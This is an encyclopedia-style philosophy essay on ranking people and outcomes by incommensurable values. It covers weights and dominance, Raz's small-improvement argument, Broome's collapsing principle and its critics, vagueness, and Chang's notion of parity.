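# Aggregating incommensurable values in ranking people and outcomes

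## Ranking by more than one value

People, policies and states of affairs can be better or worse in several ways at once, so choosing between them or ranking them requires an overall judgement. Aggregation is the step from separate judgements (this person is healthier, that one knows more) to an overall one (this person is better off). If the values share a scale, this step is arithmetic. Many philosophers and welfare economists doubt that all values share one. Some go further and hold that certain pairs of items have no overall ranking, however much anyone knows about them.

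The difficulty arises in different fields. A critic asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A social researcher asks which of two people is better off when one is healthier and the other knows more. A minister must choose between a policy that would do more for economic growth and one that would do more for the environment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered choices like the minister's, and Martijn Boot takes up Hart's worry in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017). A greater overall contribution to the public good can justify a policy, but there seems to be no scale for measuring which contribution is greater when the goods are so different.

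### Comparing in some respect

The claim that Mozart was better than Michelangelo is incomplete unless it specifies what Mozart was better at. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, argues that every comparison must be made in some respect. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or mass, but it cannot simply be greater. Philosophy may be better than a parlour game for gaining understanding and worse for relaxation. The covering consideration is the respect in which someone compares two items. It is creativity for the two artists, well-being for the two people, and something like the public good for the two policies.

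Most covering considerations have parts. In one of Chang's examples, a judge must award a prize for musical talent to one of two pianists, Anastice or Beatrice. Delightful phrasing is part of musical talent, and Anastice's phrasing is more delightful, but Beatrice may still be more talented overall. The judge also can't favour Anastice for playing the judge's favourite Chopin, because that has no bearing on talent. Naming the covering consideration rules out such irrelevant grounds, but the judge still has to combine the relevant ones.

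Specifying the value being compared also clears up some false puzzles. Apples and oranges are easy to compare as protection against scurvy. The number four and a dream cannot be compared for tastiness because neither is the kind of thing that has a taste. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable and pay them little attention. But rewording the question does not resolve every hard comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two acts, one that promotes equality and one that promotes liberty. It may be impossible to rank them by overall value, even though the second is plainly better as a way of increasing liberty. Knowing which act does more for liberty does not tell a legislator which is better overall.

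When the items are people, the covering consideration also matters because it separates the ranking from a judgment of moral worth. A researcher who ranks people by how well off they are compares their health, knowledge or opportunities, and an employer who ranks applicants compares their suitability for a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is good for the person whose life it is, which differs from that person's moral goodness. Kant distinguished what has a price from what has dignity, and Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reads him as allowing cardinal measurement only for things with a price. Someone who agrees with Kant that persons have dignity can still say that a sick person is worse off than a healthy one. People often ask who is worse off because they think everyone's life matters equally.

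### Orders, scales and weights

An ordinal ranking orders items from better to worse without specifying how much better one is than the next, like a list of runners in the order they finished. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences also have meaning. Chang distinguishes two kinds of cardinal scale. An interval scale, such as Fahrenheit, has meaningful differences but no meaningful zero. Water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length in feet, has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

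Suppose that two people have these scores out of ten, where higher is better:

| | Health | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 |

One person dominates another if the first does at least as well in every dimension and better in at least one. (Some theorems require the first to do better in every dimension.) Ana is ahead in health and Ben in knowledge, so neither dominates. Clara, who scores 8 for health and 5 for knowledge, dominates Ana because she has equal health and more knowledge, but neither she nor Ben dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives a partial ranking, one that is consistent but leaves some pairs unranked. It requires knowing only who is ahead in each dimension.

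An evaluator can close the gaps by using weights, which are numbers that fix how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. Suppose health has the weight *w* and knowledge the weight 1 − *w*, and the weighted scores are added up. Ana's total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*. Ben's is 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 2*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 4/7, about 0.57. Ana ranks higher when *w* is above that figure, and Ben ranks higher when it is below. With equal weights, Ben leads by 6 to 5.5. Given these scores, the ranking depends on the choice of *w*.

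The sum also assumes cardinal scales. Suppose the knowledge test shows only whether Ana or Ben knows more. Then scores of 3 and 4 carry the same information as scores of 3 and 7. But if Ben's 7 is replaced with a 4 and the weights stay equal, Ana wins by 5.5 to 4.5. The result changes because the sum uses the distances between scores, which the test didn't measure.

Philosophers disagree about where a defensible weight could come from. Boot cites the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who finds it unremarkable that values have distinct dimensions and argues that people can often decide sensibly as long as their priorities or weights are clear enough. Boot replies that the right weights are hard to find precisely because there is no common unit. The two positions are closer than they look, because Sen's claim applies only when people have the weights, and Boot's complaint is that in important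 cases there is no impartial argument for any particular ones.

Chang denies that dominance always holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006). A life with more pleasure, and no less of anything else, may not be better, because the extra pleasure may upset the balance of the whole. This objection applies only where the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together. Someone who accepts it could still count balance as a further dimension, and then the more pleasant life would no longer dominate.

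### One fundamental value or several

Whether a common scale exists depends in part on how many basic values there are. Value monists hold that there is only one, and that things such as friendship and knowledge are good because of what they contribute to it. Value pluralists hold that there are several, which cannot be reduced to one another or to some further value. Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, so the disagreement is about what makes them good. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that many different things were good but that they all shared a single property, goodness, in varying amounts. Monism was long the dominant view, though Blum (2023) finds only a few contemporary authors who defend it.

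The best-known statement of pluralism is *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), by the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin attacks the belief that all true values must in the end fit together, and describes human goals as "many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry". He adds that if all values had a place on one scale, people could in principle make moral decisions with a slide rule. Chang takes Berlin's "incommensurable" to mean only that two values cannot both be fully realised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* also attributes to him the claim that no "common currency" fixes the relative importance of two values in the abstract. Berlin's sentence favours this fuller reading, since it mentions rivalry and the lack of a common measure separately. Two goods can compete even when they share a measure. For example, a household cannot spend the same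 money on rent and on food, although both have a price.

Pluralism differs from relativism. A relativist, in Berlin's sense of the word, sees a moral disagreement as a difference in taste, like taking coffee black or white, where neither choice is better. Berlin, a pluralist, thought that liberty and equality are both real values with a claim on everybody, which is why a conflict between them is painful.

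Theories of well-being divide along similar lines. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, which seems to offer a single scale. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. A long-standing objection is that no single feeling is common to everything people enjoy, from eating hamburgers to reading Shakespeare, so there may be nothing for the scale to measure. Pleasure is also hard to observe, and even harder to compare between people. Partly for these reasons, economists turned to desire theories, which hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists can infer a person's preferences from their choices and construct a utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers. These numbers also look like a single scale,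 but choices between outcomes that involve no risk reveal, by themselves, only the order of a person's preferences. They do not show whether Ana's satisfied preferences amount to more than Ben's.

Pluralist theories of the good do not include a scale for comparing the goods they list. Objective list theories, which say that knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them, are one example. The word "well-being" can hide the lack of a scale because it may be only a collective name for health, pleasure, achievement and so on. If it is, someone who calls well-being the one ultimate value is still a pluralist.

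Even a single value may not provide a scale. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the higher pleasures, those of the intellect, outrank any amount of the lower. In one thought experiment, a soul waiting to be born can choose either eighty years of rich human life or the life of an oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. If only duration and intensity counted, the oyster's life would be better if it were long enough. Many people would refuse it however long it lasted, though some would accept it. Interpreters disagree about whether Mill is still a monist if he ranks pleasures by quality.

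Mill's higher pleasures rank above the lower ones, but Chang points out that two pleasures can differ in quality without either being obviously higher, such as lying lazily in the sun and suddenly hearing good news. Such differences could in principle leave two pleasures unranked, even if pleasure were the only value. More of a value is also not always better. A person can be too friendly, even by the standard of friendliness. The common argument that monism guarantees a complete ranking, because amounts of the same thing can always be compared, therefore needs further assumptions about what that thing is like.

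### No common unit, no ranking

The claim that two values, such as liberty and equality, have no common unit is easy to confuse with the claim that two particular policies or people have no ranking, but neither claim implies the other.

Items can be ranked even when the values they bear have no common unit. In an example Boot borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, the citizens of one society have much more liberty than those of another, who have only trivially more equality. Other things being equal, the first society is better, and we can judge this without a unit of liberty. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, makes the same point with justice and mercy. A policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket, whether or not justice and mercy have a common measure. An ordinal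 ranking is enough to say that one item is better than another, and a cardinal scale adds only how much better it is.

Chang also argues against the view that great differences in kind are enough to prevent a ranking. Her example is Talentlessi, a very bad painter whose work shows the same kinds of creativity as Michelangelo's, only feebly. If Mozart and Michelangelo could not be ranked because music and painting draw on such different values, then Mozart and Talentlessi could not be ranked either. But Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi. The example does not prove that Mozart and Michelangelo can be ranked, but anyone who says the difference in kind prevents it must explain why the same difference does not prevent a ranking of Mozart and Talentlessi. Boot's explanation is that a ranking fails only if the values lack a common unit, neither value is definitely more important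 than the other, and the differences on both sides are significant.

The lack of a ranking between two items also does not show that they involve different values without a common unit. Even if the lazy pleasure and the sudden one have no ranking, pleasure may be the only value involved. If two items cannot be compared at all in some respect, it follows only that no unit measures both in that respect, because such a unit would also rank them.

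Writers have added to the confusion by using "incommensurable" in different senses. The term goes back to the Pythagoreans' discovery that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. Chang stays close to this origin, applying the word to whatever lacks a common cardinal unit. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, uses it as a synonym for "incomparable". James Griffin, who wrote on well-being, applies it even when one value always outranks another, which is compatible with exact measurement.

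From here on, "incommensurable" and "incomparable" have the meanings given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values. Two items are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They are incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them. Incommensurable items could therefore still be comparable if there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, as defenders of "parity" believe. Both terms apply to items in a given respect. For values such as liberty and equality, it is clearer to say that they have no common unit.

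## Items that are neither better, worse nor equal

Items can be ranked even when the values they bear have no common unit, so showing that items are incommensurable requires evidence about the items themselves. The usual evidence is a kind of example that Joseph Raz made famous. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. To test whether they are equally good, suppose the legal career paid slightly more, making it a better legal career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would also make the legal career better than the musical one. Yet the better-paid legal career does not seem better than the musical career. If that is right, the original careers are neither better, worse nor equal, which makes them incommensurable.

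### The small-improvement argument

Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its general form, which looks like this for Raz's careers:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.
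4. Therefore the legal career is neither better than the musical career, nor worse, nor equally good.

The conclusion follows if anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that principle. The test cannot show that two things are equal, however. A very large raise might make the legal career better than the musical one even if the original careers were not equal.

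The argument began as a point about preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, name de Sousa as the first to make the argument. Raz applied it to value in the mid-1980s, in a paper and then in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published versions at about the same time. Applying the argument to value makes its conclusion much stronger. Someone who has no preference between two careers, and still has none after the raise, may just be undecided, but Raz concludes that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good.

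Premise 2 is easy to satisfy by choosing an improvement that plainly counts, such as a little more money for the same work. Premises 1 and 3 are harder to defend, because both assume that no particular way of trading off the differences is the right one. The philosopher and linguist Hans Kamp gave a similar example in 1975, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Both abilities are signs of cleverness, and nobody has a rule for weighing one against the other, so it is unclear who is cleverer. Raz's argument uses the small improvement to rule out equality, which is more careful than concluding directly from a case like this that Smith and Jones are not equally clever.

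The argument may prove too much. Dorr and colleagues imagine the chair of a hiring committee who says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A critic objects that if one candidate had taught one more class, that candidate's CV would have been better, and the chair surely doesn't think the match was that exact. The objection sounds pedantic, perhaps because people often use "equally good" in a coarse sense, for things in the same broad band, and switch to a finer standard when someone mentions a small difference. Premises 1 and 3 would then be true by the coarse standard and premise 2 by the fine one, but no single standard would make all three true. This explanation fits the CVs well but the careers less well, because people who attend to the few extra dollars still cannot say which career is better.

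### One may be better without our knowing

A critic can also reject premise 1 on the ground that one career may be better although nobody can tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester (2022) for this reply. Many real choices support it. For example, a student choosing between law and music does not know how either career will turn out. The student may therefore be unable to tell which is better, but Raz needs the stronger claim that neither is better.

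But the comparison seems no easier when the student knows exactly how both careers would go. Parfit thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts. Someone who still blames ignorance has to say that there is a fact about how the careers compare, and that the student doesn't know it. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, finds this hard to believe. It would mean that for every pair of very different careers, there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar makes one of them better, and that people are too stupid to discover it.

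Dorr and colleagues reply that such a truth is no more incredible than a single cent making the difference between a good career and one that is not good. Chang accepts that baldness may have such a hidden boundary but denies that the goodness of careers does, so her objection will persuade only those who think value differs from baldness in this way. The ignorance reply also has a weakness, because it requires a fact that no amount of information about the two careers would reveal and leaves unexplained what makes that fact hold.

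### Does the word "better" rule out gaps?

Dorr and colleagues argue from the logic of comparative expressions that items cannot be incommensurable. They defend a principle they call Comparability, which covers "better", "healthier", "funnier" and every other comparative. It holds that if two things can be assessed for a quality, at least one has at least as much of it as the other, so either one has more or they have it equally. The condition that both can be assessed excludes nonsensical questions, such as whether the square root of two is taller than the Eiffel Tower.

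One argument against incommensurability starts from an inference that people make without hesitation: if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incommensurable, this inference would fail, because Taylor's paper wouldn't be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's wouldn't be better. Yet the inference seems safe for any comparative, even one formed from an invented adjective.

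A defender of incommensurability could answer that people who compare two papers assume that the papers can be ranked, and that the inference is safe only on that assumption. Dorr and colleagues test this answer with conditional sentences, which normally preserve such assumptions. For example, someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. A teacher can say that Taylor will get only an A− even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, and the remark sounds fine when Taylor's paper is better written and Kyle's is more accurate. The teacher does not seem to be assuming that the papers can be ranked.

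Their second argument uses the principle that a good career is better than a career that is not good. In a series of clarinet careers that differ only in pay, each paying ten dollars more than the last, the lowest is not a good career and the highest is, so somewhere a career that is not good is next to one that is. By Raz's reasoning, there should be some legal career that is incommensurable with both of these neighbours. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the lower clarinet career, and if it is not good, the upper clarinet career is better than it, so it is not incommensurable with both.

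One response is that no legal career is incommensurable with both of those neighbours. But then the difficulty of trading off law against music, which supposedly prevents a ranking everywhere else in the series, disappears at this point. It would have to disappear again at the line between good and very good careers, and at every similar line. The other response is to deny that a good career is always better than one that isn't good. Gustafsson (2020) rejects this principle for "good", and *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) answers the arguments that Dorr and colleagues base on it.

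A defender who denies the principle can say that it holds in clear cases and fails only in borderline ones. Dorr and colleagues answer that people also accept it as a general statement, for example that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't. The dispute is then about whether confidence in such a general statement should outweigh a judgement about two particular careers. Neither is obviously the better guide, because ordinary speakers rarely think about borderline careers when they accept the general statement, and philosophers who judge the careers seldom check what their judgements imply for a whole series.

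Comparability would not make rankings easier to find, or even fill the gaps that dominance leaves. Dorr and colleagues treat a phrase such as "at least as edifying and entertaining" as two comparisons joined together, so two books can each fail to be at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Similarly, if Ana is healthier and Ben more knowledgeable, neither is at least as healthy and knowledgeable as the other. Comparability implies that one of them is better off or that they are equally well off, but it doesn't specify how to weigh health against knowledge. Dorr and colleagues attribute apparent gaps in comparability to vagueness. People say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either, and nobody concludes that neither description is true of him.

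### A gap or a blurred line

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know how many hairs they have. "Better" may have borderline cases too. If the two careers are a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, whereas if they are incommensurable, it is false. Raz accepted that value comparisons can be vague but thought that real incommensurability exists as well.

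Vagueness about weights can make two people seem neither better off, worse off nor equally well off. Suppose that Ana scores 8 for health and 3 for knowledge, Ben scores 5 and 7, and all weights on health from 0.5 to 0.7 are equally acceptable, with the rest going to knowledge. The two tie when the weight on health is 4/7, Ana leads when it is higher, and Ben leads when it is lower. In supervaluation theory, a widely held account of vagueness, a sharpening is an acceptable way of making a vague term precise. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Here each acceptable weight gives a sharpening of "better off", so it is neither true nor false that Ana is better off than Ben. But on every acceptable weight, one of them is better off or they are equally well off, so it is true that one of these relations holds, even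 though it is not true of any particular one.

If Ana's knowledge score rises from 3 to 3.2, she is better off than before, but the comparison with Ben remains unsettled. He still leads by 6 to 5.6 with equal weights, and she leads by 6.56 to 5.6 with a weight of 0.7 on health. This is the pattern in Raz's example, but here no items are incommensurable. At a weight of exactly 4/7 on health, the original scores tie, so premise 1 is true, but the improvement then puts Ana ahead, so premise 3 is false. At every other weight, premise 1 is false. Dorr and colleagues likewise hold that no premise of the small-improvement argument is definitely false, but that the premises are definitely not all true.

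In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, the philosopher John Broome (1997) finds something similar in Amartya Sen's work. Sen considers a range of weights for different people's interests and counts one option as better than another if it comes out ahead on every set of weights in the range. Clara (8 and 5) does not dominate Ben, but she would still be better off than him by this test, because she leads whenever health has a weight above 0.4. A range of weights can therefore rank pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Broome points out that Sen does not say what follows when neither option leads throughout the range. Sen could treat the claim that either option is better as false or as indeterminate, and Broome thinks indeterminate would be the more natural answer.

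### Broome's collapsing principle

Broome also makes the stronger claim that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist in the same comparison. He sets up the argument with what he calls a standard configuration, in which one item stays fixed and a continuous line of other items runs from better to worse. The fixed item might be an adventurous career, and the line might consist of secure careers that differ only in income. The secure careers at the top pay well enough to be better than the adventurous one, and those at the bottom pay badly enough to be worse. Between them there may be a zone where the comparison has no determinate answer. Piggins and Salles (2007) use the same device for two job candidates, where one candidate's research stays fixed while the quality of that candidate's teaching varies.

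If exactly one secure career is neither better nor worse than the adventurous one, Broome takes the two to be equally good. If there are several, none of them can be equal to the adventurous career. If one were, every secure career above it would be better than the adventurous one and every secure career below it would be worse, so only one would be neither. The zone these careers make up could be indeterminate in two ways. In hard indeterminacy, which is incommensurability in Raz's sense, it is false that a secure career in the zone is better than the adventurous one, and false that it is worse. In soft indeterminacy, which is vagueness, these claims are neither true nor false.

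It is natural to suppose that a hard zone has blurred edges, so that no exact salary marks the place where secure careers stop being better. Broome argues that this is impossible, using his collapsing principle. For any items *x* and *y*:

*If it is false that* y *is better than* x*, but not false that* x *is better than* y*, then* x *is better than* y*.*

A statement is "not false" here if it is true or if it is neither true nor false. Broome intends the principle to hold for every comparative, not only "better".

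The collapsing principle implies that a hard zone must have sharp edges. Suppose the upper edge were blurred, and take a secure career on that edge. It is either in the zone or above it, and either way it is false that the adventurous career is better. Because the edge is blurred, it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better. Since it is false that the adventurous career is better and not false that the secure one is, the principle implies that the secure career is better. It therefore lies above the zone, which contradicts the assumption that it is on a blurred edge. The same reasoning applies to every career on the upper edge and, with the roles reversed, to every career on the lower one.

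Broome finds sharp edges implausible because nobody could detect them, so he concludes that the zone is soft. His own view still has a sharp edge, at the exact point where "this career is better" stops being true and becomes neither true nor false. Broome calls this the lesser evil because the change is smaller than one from true to false.

Someone could accept sharp edges by holding that one outcome is better than another if and only if it dominates the other, meaning that it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Broome answers with a case in which a piece of good luck could go to either of two people. One already has plenty and would hardly benefit, while the other would escape grinding poverty. Anyone who thinks that outcomes can be better or worse at all should say that the outcome in which the second person gets the good luck is better, although neither outcome dominates the other.

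Broome defends the collapsing principle by arguing that the slightest asymmetry between two things is enough to make one greater than the other. He imagines naming a new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose two candidates remain, Exe and Wye. Wye is definitely not the greater, but it is not false that Exe is. Exe should then plainly get the suburb, and Broome thinks this could not be so plain unless Exe were the greater. But an official might reasonably choose Exe just because Exe has some chance of counting as the greater and Wye has none, even if it is unclear whether Exe is the greater.

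### Counterexamples and repairs

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious. One of his examples concerns Alf and Beth, two philosophers who match in every respect except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, then it is false that Beth is better, and neither true nor false that Alf is. Yet the collapsing principle implies that Alf is better. Broome replies that the example merely assumes the kind of indeterminacy his principle excludes. In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) sides with Broome's account over Raz's but limits the principle to cases where it is determinate which properties count.

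Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample that neither reply answers. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A has ten tall men. Set B has ten tall men and an eleventh who is borderline tall. Set C has eleven tall men. It is false that A is settaller than B, and not false that B is settaller than A, so by the collapsing principle B is settaller than A. This requires B's eleventh man to be tall. But the principle also implies that C is settaller than B, which requires him not to be tall. The principle therefore yields a contradiction from the existence of a borderline-tall man.

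"Settaller" is an artificial word, but Elson gets the same result with "better as a holiday destination". A traveller prefers large countries to small ones and does not otherwise care about size. Ireland, France and China are equally attractive apart from size, and France is borderline large. The collapsing principle implies that France is better than Ireland, so France must be large. It also implies that China is better than France, so France must not be large. Constantinescu's restriction does not help, because size certainly matters to this traveller. Broome also cannot deny that borderline cases exist, because he wants to use them to explain incommensurability.

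Dorr and colleagues, who share Broome's suspicion of incommensurability, also reject the collapsing principle. Their example uses "heavier", which Broome offers as a model of how the slightest advantage settles a comparison. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at one moment it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is already heavier than its original bronze, so it includes the crown. The principle also implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue does not include all of the crown.

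The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Gustafsson (2018) among the critics with counterexamples. *A more plausible collapsing principle* (Herlitz and Andersson 2018) proposes a weaker principle designed to avoid the most common type of counterexample. Any such repair has to let Elson's eleventh man remain borderline while ruling out the blurred edges of a hard zone. Elson doubts that a principled restriction can exclude his cases without leaving the principle very little to apply to.

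Other critics leave the principle aside. Chang questions whether Broome's continuous line of careers always exists. A small change in a career may introduce a consideration that did not matter before, or upset the career's overall balance and make it worse. This objection limits how often the argument applies, but it has little force against Broome's example of secure careers that differ only in pay. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) adds vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability. If the model is coherent, a real gap can have vague edges.

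Broome's proof therefore fails unless someone finds a better version of the principle, though many comparisons may still be vague. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle and argues that it explains most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. The view's main attraction is that it relies only on vagueness, which nearly everyone already believes in, and the example of Ana and Ben shows that vague weights are enough to produce Raz's pattern.

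Chang objects that hard comparisons differ from cases of vagueness. If the actor Jason Statham is a borderline case of baldness, people can settle the question by deciding to call him bald. Someone who cannot rank a career in investment banking against one in interior design cannot simply declare that banking is better, because the question of how the careers compare would remain open. Defenders of the vagueness view answer that people feel uneasy about such a declaration when a lot is at stake. Chang replies that a teacher feels the same unease when judging which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, even though hardly anything depends on the answer.

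Dorr and colleagues doubt that the contrast is real. Whether a career is good is surely vague. In a series of careers that changes gradually from good to not good, people are reluctant to say that any one career is good and the next is not. They cannot settle where the line falls by decree, just as they cannot settle by decree whether banking is better than design. If this is right, the open question that Chang describes arises for vague evaluative words in general and does not show that anything besides vagueness is present. Chang could answer that it is easier to draw an arbitrary line among similar careers than to rank very different ones arbitrarily, and she does describe the line around good lives as arbitrary.

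The disagreement matters to anyone who constructs a ranking. If Ana and Ben are incommensurable, a table that places either of them first, or ranks them equally, is wrong about them. If "better off" is merely vague, a table based on an acceptable weight makes the term precise in one permissible way, much as a legal age of adulthood does for "adult". Chang supports a third possibility, that Ana and Ben stand in some further positive relation, with a chaining argument that starts from plainly comparable items.

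### Goods that may resist comparison by their nature

Raz has another argument for incommensurability that does not depend on small improvements. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explains the indignation by the symbolic meaning of the exchange, since part of being a companion is refusing to treat companionship as comparable with money. He does not think companionship is worth more than any sum, because then people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they need not be. In his view, they have chosen a kind of life that may be fulfilling in many ways but leaves them incapable of companionship.

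Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Companionship and money would be incommensurable for people who belong to a practice such as marriage and possibly comparable for others. Raz could accept this, since he thinks that social conventions help to make companionship what it is. But even if people must believe that companionship and money are incommensurable in order to be good companions, the belief might be false, just as a goalkeeper may need to believe falsely that every shot can be saved. Raz therefore needs the stronger claim that refusing to compare them helps to determine the value of companionship. A claim of this kind is plausible for marriage and friendship but much less plausible for health and knowledge, because comparing health with knowledge doesn't make anyone less healthy.

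Elizabeth Anderson, a moral and political philosopher, argues that if comparing the overall value of two goods would serve no practical function, no statement about which is better is true or false. She says that ranking every work of art by its aesthetic value, for example, would be boring and foolish. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim instead of ranking the options. And if someone could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, they would ask what they owe to each person rather than weigh the value of a mother against that of a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Anderson's view really supports indeterminacy, since it makes these comparisons neither true nor false.

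Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, and that whims settle only a small range of choices. A museum with money for one painting has a reason to compare two works, even if a ranking of all art would be absurd. Chang also thinks the case of the mother and the friend wrongly assumes that comparable goods must share some value. The first reply is strongest where public money is involved. A government that wants to help its worst-off districts has a practical reason to compare poor health in one with poor schooling in another, so by Anderson's standard that comparison is not pointless.

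## Rough equality and parity as further value relations

Suppose two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. The judges find that neither the first poet nor the novelist is the worse candidate, and that the second poet is slightly better than the first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit denied that the judges must therefore rank the second poet above the novelist. Raz concluded from the same pattern, known as the small-improvement argument, that such items cannot be compared, but Parfit thought the judges had compared the first poet with the novelist. Many poets would have been worse candidates than this novelist, and many novelists would have been worse than this poet, so it is informative to say that neither of these two is worse. Parfit called the relation rough equality, and in later work imprecise equality.

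If he was right, "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover all the ways two items can compare, and incommensurable items can still be comparable.

### Imprecise equality

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. He denies that this imprecision comes from vague concepts, and thinks it would remain "if we knew the full facts". He thinks it is a mistake to picture the goodness of things as their position on a line. On a line, a thing that starts above another and sinks smoothly until it is below must at some point be exactly level with it. But Parfit thinks that no scale weighs the length of a pain against its intensity, so no particular length would make a short, intense pain and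 a long, mild one exactly equally bad.

Someone who explains these cases by vagueness can accept most of this, because vague weights would also leave no length that is definitely the right one. Parfit also claims it is true, not merely unsettled, that neither pain is worse. His examples do not establish this. He extends the claim to the untidiness of rooms and the difficulty of climbing mountains, but "untidy" and "hard to climb" have obvious borderline cases.

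Parfit has a better argument that very different things can be compared at all. People asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius may first say the question makes no sense. They then notice that Bach was a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein a greater genius than many bad composers. This should persuade them that scientists and composers can be compared, but it would not lead them to think that Einstein and Bach might be exactly equal.

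In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang accepts imprecision but objects to the word "equality". In conversation, Parfit spoke of six relations, the precise and imprecise versions of "better than", "worse than" and "equal to". Something imprecisely better than another thing is still better than it. But imprecisely equal things are not equal, because a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other, as it would if they were equal. Chang concludes that Parfit had found a fourth relation, which deserves its own name, "parity".

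To explain how a fourth relation is possible, Chang distinguishes the size of a difference in value from its direction. If one item is better, the difference has a size and favours that item. If two items are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. Incomparable items have no difference in value, not even one of zero. Nonzero differences in length or weight always have a direction, but Chang sees no reason to expect the same of creativity or justice, which may not have the structure of physical quantities.

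### Mozart, Michelangelo and a chain of sculptors

Some writers define "incomparable" as "neither better, worse nor equally good", which would rule out parity by definition. Chang answers with a story about two communities. One believes that comparable things must be better or worse than each other, and the other believes that they can also be equal. When an angler from each community meet, the one who believes in equality points to a fish and its exact duplicate, which are surely comparable although neither is better. The anglers seem to be arguing about something real. If so, the meaning of "comparable" does not fix how many value relations there are, and someone can argue for parity as a fourth relation just as the angler argued for equality as a third.

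Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues for parity by elimination. Suppose that Mozart seems neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. The rival explanations to parity are that one of these three relations holds but nobody knows which, that the two artists are incomparable, and that the case is borderline.

Chang answers the appeal to ignorance with a small-improvement case in which it is hard to believe that there is a hidden fact about which item is better. Someone sips a pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. People have special authority about what tastes better to them, so it would be odd to tell this person that one drink does taste better to them but that they cannot find out which. Jeff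 McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might have faded by the time the person tasted the tea. Chang replies that the example could instead use two dresses that someone sees side by side. A critic can still say that the argument works only for matters of taste, where being better involves little more than seeming better.

The chaining argument is directed at people who think that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Start with Michelangelo and imagine a sculptor exactly like him except for being slightly less creative in one respect. Imagine another who is slightly less creative than that, and continue until the series reaches Talentlessi, the hopeless artist of Chang's earlier example, here a sculptor. Mozart is plainly comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative. The argument then climbs back up the series with the help of this premise:

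*If two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single dimension cannot make them incomparable.*

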